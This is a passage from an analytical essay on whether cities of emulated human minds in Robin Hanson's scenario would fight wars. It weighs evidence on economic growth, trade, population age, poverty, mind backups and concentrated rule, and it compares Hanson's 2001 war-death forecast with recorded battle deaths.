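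Emulated cities would be extremely industrial, so Gat's explanation might seem to favour peace. Industry could discourage war partly by making investment a better way to get rich than conquest. Capturing an undamaged city of equal size would double the winner's economy, but so would three weeks of peaceful growth.

For a kilo-em, however, those three weeks last about 57 years. Hanson estimates that the world economy doubled about every 1,000 years in the farming era and every 15 years recently. A kilo-em ruler would therefore see growth about a quarter as fast as ours, but far faster than an ancient ruler saw. Conquest would tempt such a ruler more than it tempts a modern government, but much less than it tempted Athens.

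Systems of city-states usually ended when one power absorbed them. Morris (2012), in *The Evolution of War*, argues that farming made it hard for the losers of wars to move away, so over the long run they became part of larger societies whose governments kept the peace inside their borders. Defeated emulations could flee over the cables if another city would take them, but they would have to leave their hardware to the winning city, which would still grow. Morris also describes long periods in which wars broke large societies apart again, so conquest might not bring lasting peace.

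Leagues were a less violent way for city-states to combine. The cities of the Achaean League in southern Greece shared a government and an army, and kept much of their local independence until Rome defeated them in 146 BC. But a league with one dominant member can turn into an empire. Athens led an alliance against Persia from 478 BC, came to treat its allies' contributions as tribute, and used force against those that tried to leave. Smaller emulated cities would run the same risk if they asked the largest city to protect them.

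The closest parallel to Hanson's half a dozen cities is Italy after 1454, when five main powers had absorbed most of the smaller ones. They made peace at Lodi and formed a league, and for 40 years they fought only limited wars, because the others tended to combine against any state that grew too strong. The balance collapsed when France invaded in 1494. Kilo-ems would live through 40 years in about two weeks. A city that doubled every three weeks would gain only about 12% in that time on one that doubled every four, so a similar balance might well hold, though it would be much harder to maintain after a few months.

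### Trade between cities that make almost everything

Trade should discourage war, because fighting interrupts it. If each city would lose trade worth 0.05 of the stake, their combined losses from war rise by 0.1 and the range of acceptable settlements widens by the same amount. The effect is smaller if the cities can easily find other trading partners.

Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, used data on military conflicts between 1950 and 2000 to test how trade affects war. Countries that traded more with each other were less likely to fight each other. But countries that were more open to trade with the rest of the world were more likely to fight any given partner, because they depended on that partner less. Harrison and Wolf (2009), in *The Frequency of Wars*, report that conflicts between pairs of states have become steadily more frequent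 since 1870, while trade and the number of states have both grown. This does not show that trade causes war, because having more states also creates more pairs that could fight.

Hanson expects emulated cities to produce most goods locally, because transport would be slow compared with economic growth. A cargo that spends three weeks at sea ties up money that could have doubled in that time, so it has to sell for about twice what it cost. Ten hours on an aircraft would add only about 1.4%, plus freight charges. Cities might therefore keep trading light, valuable goods such as chips, but make nearly all their heavy machinery themselves.

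Tomasik reports a similar worry about nanotechnology from the writer Mike Treder, who suggested that countries able to make their own goods and energy would have less reason to refrain from a pre-emptive attack. Tomasik replies that these countries would still be desperate to trade knowledge, for fear of falling behind. But he thinks the leading country might attack everyone else before it lost its lead.

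Hanson has been sceptical about predictions of self-sufficiency. In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), he wrote that the worldwide division of labour had made humans rich and that he did not expect us to give it up soon. His two views are compatible if each city is big enough to contain nearly every specialized trade, as a city of billions could be. Such a city would lose little by cutting itself off from the others.

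Files would still be easy to send, so the most valuable trade might be in software, designs and trained minds. This may promote peace less than trade in electricity or chips. A city that imports electricity depends on its neighbour every day, but if it had bought a copy of that neighbour's best engineer, it could keep copying her even after the two cities went to war.

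## Whether an older, poorer and backed-up population would go to war

Growth and trade affect what a city could gain or lose by fighting, but whether its people would want a war, or put up with one, also depends on their age, their income and whether they have backups. In Hanson's scenario, most emulations have lived 50 or more subjective years, earn little more than the rent on their hardware, and can restart from an archive if an attack destroys their running copy. There is plenty of human evidence about age and war, less about income, and almost none about backups.

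### Young men and war deaths

Christian Mesquida and Neil Wiener of York University in Canada compared societies by their *male age ratio*, the number of men aged 15 to 29 for every 100 men aged 30 or over. In *Male Age Composition and Severity of Conflicts* (1999), they found that this ratio consistently accounted for more than a third of the variation in how deadly conflicts were. They think young men form fighting groups mainly to win resources that help them attract and keep mates.

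Hanson (2001), in *World Peace, Thanks To Old Men?*, turned this finding into a forecast. He estimated from Mesquida and Wiener's data on combat deaths in 88 countries from 1980 to 1993 that deaths in a typical country fell by a factor of two to three for every ten-point drop in the ratio. A similar link appeared in 12 tribal societies and 15 former Soviet republics. It also held when Mesquida and Wiener controlled for wealth, inequality, democracy or population density, one at a time. Hanson thought the age mix was probably the cause, because it changes slowly and few wars kill enough people to alter it much.

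The world's average ratio had fallen from about 84 in 1980 to 62 in 2000, and projections put it at 47 by 2020. Hanson concluded that war deaths might fall by 30 to 50% or more per decade for the next few decades. He included the lower figure because he expected most of the deaths to occur in the countries with the most young men, and the ratio to fall more slowly there.

The table compares this forecast with recorded battle deaths. The first figure, about 100,000 in 2000, comes from the Human Security Centre's *Human Security Report 2005* (2005). The later counts come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, as reported in HuffPost's *World Backsliding on Peace* for 2011 and 2014, *The Peace That Never Came* for 2019 and 2022, and Rustad (2026) in *Conflict Trends* for 2025.

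| Year | If deaths fell 50% per decade | If deaths fell 30% per decade | Recorded battle deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 47,000 | 68,000 | under 25,000 |
| 2014 | 38,000 | 61,000 | over 100,000 |
| 2019 | 27,000 | 51,000 | 53,000 |
| 2022 | 22,000 | 46,000 | 277,000 |
| 2025 | 18,000 | 41,000 | 153,000 |

The forecast looked excellent in 2011 and respectable in 2019, but it has since failed badly. Choosing a different starting year would not change this, because more people died in battle in 2025 than in any year from 1998 to 2002. Battle deaths per person were also higher in 2025, even though the world's population has grown by about a third since 2000. Rustad reports more battle deaths in the past five years than in the twenty years before that.

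According to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), the war between Russia and Ukraine caused about 62% of battle deaths in 2025. Neither country has many young men. The number of conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, the most since records began in 1946.

Hanson had warned that death tolls vary so much that the total would be hard to predict even if he was right about the typical country. That is a fair defence in a world of 200 states, where one huge war can outweigh many small but real improvements. Being right about the typical city would be less reassuring if there were only half a dozen of them, because one war could involve a third of the population.

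### Do older states start fewer wars?

*Why Old Societies are the Most Peaceful and Young Societies are Conflict Prone* (Brooks, Brooks and colleagues, 2019) reports that in countries with a median age above 30, a life expectancy above 75 and fewer than two births per woman, the likelihood of conflict between states is a quarter to a third below its peak.

The political demographer Richard Cincotta found the pattern convincing when he reviewed the study in *Article Review 126* (2019), but his figures show that the effect is modest. He notes that the risk peaked at about four conflicts per 1,000 yearly observations, in countries with a median age near 20. A fall of a quarter to a third would leave about three. The study covered 1960 to 2001 and counted uses of force short of war. Cincotta also points out that countries have tended to become stable liberal democracies at a median age of about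 29, so it is hard to know whether age or democracy explains the lower risk.

One member of the team, the political scientist Mark Haas, has since made the case at length in a book, *The Geriatric Peace*. In an essay adapted from it, *The Coming Pax Geriatrica* (2025), he reports that in the main states that started violent conflicts between 2012 and 2023, people aged 65 or over made up an average of 5% of the population, about half the worldwide average. He acknowledges Russia as an exception, but it is a very large one when measured by deaths.

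Others argue that ageing can make a state more dangerous. On her blog, The Future Faces of War (2015), the political scientist Jennifer Sciubba describes finding that Russia was most aggressive towards its neighbours when its population was shrinking fastest. bne IntelliNews' *Why global population collapse will keep the wars coming* cites Hal Brands and Michael Beckley, who think ageing powers with slowing economies gamble on war because they expect to be weaker later. Ageing wouldn't shrink an emulated city, which could make more copies of people at their peak. But the city could still fall behind a faster-growing rival, which would give it the same reason to fight.

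### How much of the age effect would survive?

Hanson's emulations would be older than the people of nearly any country today. If one male emulation in 20 were subjectively 15 to 29 and the rest were older, the male age ratio would be about 5 younger males per 100 older ones. Extending Hanson's 2001 estimate from a ratio of 47 down to 5 implies that war deaths would fall by a factor of between 18 and 100. That figure is unreliable because it extrapolates so far beyond the data. A better way to judge is to ask why older human societies might fight less and whether each reason would apply to software.

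Most of the reasons Haas gives depend on young people being scarce and old people being expensive. Japan filled only 93% of its authorized military posts between 2000 and 2021, and Russia has had to raise soldiers' pay. A city of emulations could make as many copies of one good soldier as its spare hardware could run. If it had archived a bold 22-year-old, it could have an army of 22-year-olds within minutes, however old everyone else was.

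Pensions for emulations would not take much money away from weapons either. Haas reports that governments become significantly less likely to start a militarized dispute once social welfare takes more than 25% of their budget. But a thousand retired emulations running at a thousandth of a worker's speed would cost about as much as one worker. Haas also expects ageing to slow economic growth and leave less money for war, whereas the emulated economy would double every few weeks.

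Competition for mates would probably weaken, though the population might be mostly male. Oesterheld notes two reasons Hanson gives for expecting a male majority: workaholics tend to be men, and men are more competitive. The male age ratio would not reflect this majority, since it compares young men only with older ones. Hanson expects some emulations to let anyone copy them as lovers, so nobody would have to be without a partner, whereas a large surplus of men in a human society could leave many without one. He also thinks society might suppress the sex drive, since emulations don't need sex to reproduce, and that this would make men more sympathetic.

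Attitudes are the part of the age effect most likely to carry over to emulated minds. Haas cites a Pew Research Center analysis of American surveys from the early 1960s to the mid-2000s, in which the elderly were consistently the most wary of using military force. The elderly of 1965 and 2005 belonged to different generations, so this looks like an effect of age and not of one generation's experiences. In Chinese surveys from the 2010s, older citizens were also less willing to send troops.

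Whether emulations would share this caution depends on what causes it. If people become cautious by living through wars and seeing confident plans fail, a copy with 50 years of memories would be cautious from the moment it started. If the cause is a weakening body or the prospect of few remaining years, an emulation that never fell ill and could expect to work for another century might lack it. Surveys can't separate these explanations because human bodies and memories age together. Cincotta says it isn't clear which of the proposed causes, if any, explain why older states fight less.

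*Youth bulge and civil war* (Yair and Miodownik, 2016) found that a country's share of young adults explains only non-ethnic civil wars. An older population might therefore be less prone to a revolt by short-lived copies against their employers, which would resemble a revolution. But fighting between clans would be closer to an ethnic conflict, where the population's age seems to make little difference.

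Age might also affect whether cities keep their promises. The Future Faces of War summarizes a study by Sciubba and Tongfi Kim of alliances between 1950 and 2000, which found that states with many young people were much more likely to break them. They argue that youthful populations make politics unstable, and that new leaders then drop old commitments or break unpopular ones to please the public. An emulated city with no young people could be just as unreliable if shifting coalitions of clans kept replacing one another in government.

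### Poverty without hunger

Among human states, poverty is linked much more clearly to civil war than to war between states. Fearon and the political scientist David Laitin found in 2003 that poor countries were much more likely to have civil wars. They thought the main reason was that poor governments have weak armies and police. The economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler put more weight on the fact that poor recruits give up little income when they join a rebellion.

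Neither explanation fits emulated workers well. Their government could be rich and could watch them through the hardware they ran on. A poor human rebel can live off the land or get food from sympathetic villagers. An emulation without savings that stopped work to rebel could not pay its rent and would stop running, unless the rebels had computers of their own. This would make small rebellions harder to sustain, but would also give rebels a reason to seize hardware immediately.

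The sociologist Gunnar Heinsohn doubted that poverty was a cause of war. swisspeace quotes him as saying, "People beg for bread, people shoot for social positions." He blamed large numbers of young men without prospects. Emulations might have less of this problem than any human society, because employers would mostly make copies to fill particular jobs. Trouble would be more likely when those jobs ended and the copies did not want to be shut down.

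Rapid population growth might itself be dangerous. Acemoglu, Fergusson and Johnson (2017), in *Population and Civil War*, studied the worldwide health improvements that began in the 1940s. Countries that started with more deaths from infectious disease gained more in life expectancy and population, and had more social conflict over the next 40 years. A new emulation would normally come with new hardware to run it, so population growth need not leave less for everyone else unless the city ran short of electricity or cooling.

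For war between states, however, the evidence suggests, if anything, that greater wealth makes conflict more likely. Haas cites Harrison and Wolf, who found that states have started more militarized disputes as their total output and output per person have grown. A stronger economy makes it relatively cheaper for a state to pursue its aims by force.

Hanson once took a similar view. His 2001 essay mentioned an estimate that the twentieth century had by far the most war deaths per person in 5,000 years. Earlier centuries had almost certainly had a very high male age ratio too, but the world had been much poorer, so he suggested that "perhaps both wealth and youth make war more likely". In *The Age of Em*, he instead says that poverty suggests more war. His earlier guess seems better supported for wars between cities, because a city pays for its army out of its total output, however little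 each worker earns.

### Patriotic, disciplined and law-abiding

Poverty could also lead to war by changing what people value. Hanson expects low wages to push emulations back towards farmer culture. In the passages Oesterheld quotes, farmer-like people prize self-sacrifice, patriotism and honour, and accept authority and hierarchy more readily. They are also "more comfortable with war" and less bothered by violence against foreigners.

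Hanson draws partly on surveys that compare the values of rich and poor nations today. But people in poor nations often live with disease, crime and the possibility of hunger, and this insecurity, rather than low pay, may shape their values. Emulations would face much less of it. The first emulations would also remember lives in rich countries, because their owners would scan successful people at the peak of their careers.

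Competition could still push emulations towards some farmer-like values even if their sense of security did not change. Employers would copy disciplined workers who are content with few possessions more often, because they gain from such workers, but they have no obvious reason to favor workers who are comfortable with war. Hanson treats the farmer's values as a package, and the forecast of more war depends on whether emulations selected for discipline and contentment would also be comfortable with war.

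Hanson thinks selection for productivity would make emulations unusually intelligent, conscientious, agreeable and calm. This is another reason to expect them to be peaceable, since smarter people tend to be more cooperative and law-abiding. But he also thinks they would be about as successful as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions, and people like that may compete very hard even if they obey the law.

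The two predictions conflict less than they seem to. Cooperative, law-abiding workers commit few crimes and seldom rebel, but if their government legally declares war, they will probably report for duty and serve well. Patriotism would make them more willing to fight. Such a population would make civil war less likely but also give its government a better army. Only smart people's tendency to favour trade with foreigners is a direct reason to expect peace with other cities.

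### What backups change

When a human soldier dies, the family loses that person for good, and such grief restrains human governments from going to war. Among emulations that grief would mostly disappear, because one killed in battle would lose only its memories of the minutes since its last backup, as long as the backup survived.

Haas expects this grief to matter more as families shrink. In China, parents who had lost their only permitted child demonstrated in Beijing every year throughout the 2010s. Haas thinks leaders may become more cautious about war if they expect such protests. A soldier restored from an archive leaves no bereaved parents, and most emulations wouldn't have children anyway. Oesterheld suggests that emulations might come to care more about the clan's survival than about its individual members, as many people care more about a species than about each animal in it.

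The economist and political scientist Chris Blattman doubts that family size makes much difference even among humans. In Conversations with Tyler's *Chris Blattman on War and Centralized Power* (2022), he argued that where leaders answer to the public, war is so painful that people already have overwhelming reasons to oppose it, and having one child instead of two adds little. This is a good objection to Haas, but it makes backups look more dangerous, because they would remove much of the pain that Blattman thinks makes people oppose war. Even a government fully accountable to its citizens could go to war if they expected to lose only an afternoon's memories.

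Blattman thinks America's war in Afghanistan lasted so long because the United States lost only tens of lives a year and spent perhaps 1% of national output, which leaders would accept in exchange for a reputation for not tolerating attacks. Two emulated cities with good backups might keep up a war like that for 20 subjective years, which would be about a calendar week for kilo-ems.

Backups would make small wars easier to tolerate, since hardly anyone would fear a skirmish that destroyed running copies and a few racks of computers. Most of the fear of large wars would remain, because everyone would still be afraid of a war that could destroy the archives or lead to mind theft. This works against Hanson's forecast of fewer small wars and more large ones.

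Leaders are a separate case, because human leaders seldom die in the wars they start and have more to fear from what happens to them after a defeat. Suppose a ruler values staying in power at 1, a safe exile at 0.6 and permanent death at 0. A war offers a 60% chance of a victory worth 1.3, and defeat means permanent death. The war is worth 0.78 to the ruler, which is less than 1, so the ruler keeps the peace. If an ally holds the ruler's archive and would run it in safe exile after a defeat, the same war is worth 1.02, and the ruler attacks.

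The archive might also make the war easier to end. Tyler Cowen, who interviewed Blattman, suggested that a leader who does not expect to survive has reason to take extreme risks, possibly including a nuclear attack. Suppose the ruler in the example is losing, and escalation offers a one in five chance of keeping power. The ruler would escalate if surrender meant death, since 0.2 is better than 0, but would surrender if it meant exile, worth 0.6. This holds only if the ally would refuse to run the archive of a ruler who escalated. Otherwise escalation would be worth 0.68, more than exile.

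A backup could make a ruler bolder before a war and less desperate near the end of one. But the risk that an enemy would capture the backup could make the ruler more cautious beforehand and more desperate near the end, because a victorious city could go beyond a single execution and punish copies of the ruler for as long as it liked.

### Who decides

The population's age, income and fear of death matter less if only a few people decide whether to fight, because a ruler who answers to nobody can ignore the harm a war does to everyone else. Russia invaded Ukraine even though it is one of the world's older countries and Vladimir Putin, who ordered the invasion, was 69. When asked which factors best explain why some countries go to war, Blattman chose the concentration of power. He called it perhaps the most important factor in history and the one his fellow political economists discuss least.

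If Blattman is right, the strong central rulers Hanson expects, with copies of themselves in sensitive posts, are one of the most worrying features of the scenario. Blattman also distinguishes what makes a state stronger from what weakens its reasons to avoid fighting. A fast, well-coordinated government would have more bargaining power, which need not lead to war if its rivals recognize that power. The danger is that such a government would no longer need its citizens' consent.

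Government by copies could also produce worse judgement. Blattman recommends that governments appoint devil's advocates, because groups tend to rely on the opinions their members already hold. If the ruler, the defence minister and the head of intelligence were recent copies of one person, they would all hold the same opinion. They might all overrate the city's chances of victory for the same reason. A ruler could avoid this by hiring outsiders, but would lose some of the trust that made copies attractive.

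Emulations would have some new ways to hold a ruler to account. Hanson suggests that leaders could reassure wary citizens by, for example, letting a copy of a well-known critic judge the secret case for a war inside a safe. But a ruler strong enough to start a war for private reasons could refuse to do this. Hanson also imagines cities that commit themselves to *decision markets*, in which people bet on what would follow from each option and the government takes the option with the best forecast. A city run this way to maximize its profits would avoid a war that served only the ruler, but it would still start one that bettors expected to be profitable.

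Spreading power widely has risks too. Blattman worries that "little pockets of autocracy", small groups answerable only to themselves, can push a society into violence. Cowen objected that having many such groups is closer to the opposite of centralized power, and that the First World War came about partly because small countries dragged in their larger allies. Blattman replied that researchers do not yet understand well how fragmenting coalitions lead to violence. In an emulated city without a strong ruler, a clan that controlled some of the weapons might answer to nobody. It could attack a neighbour for its own reasons and leave the other clans to face the retaliation.
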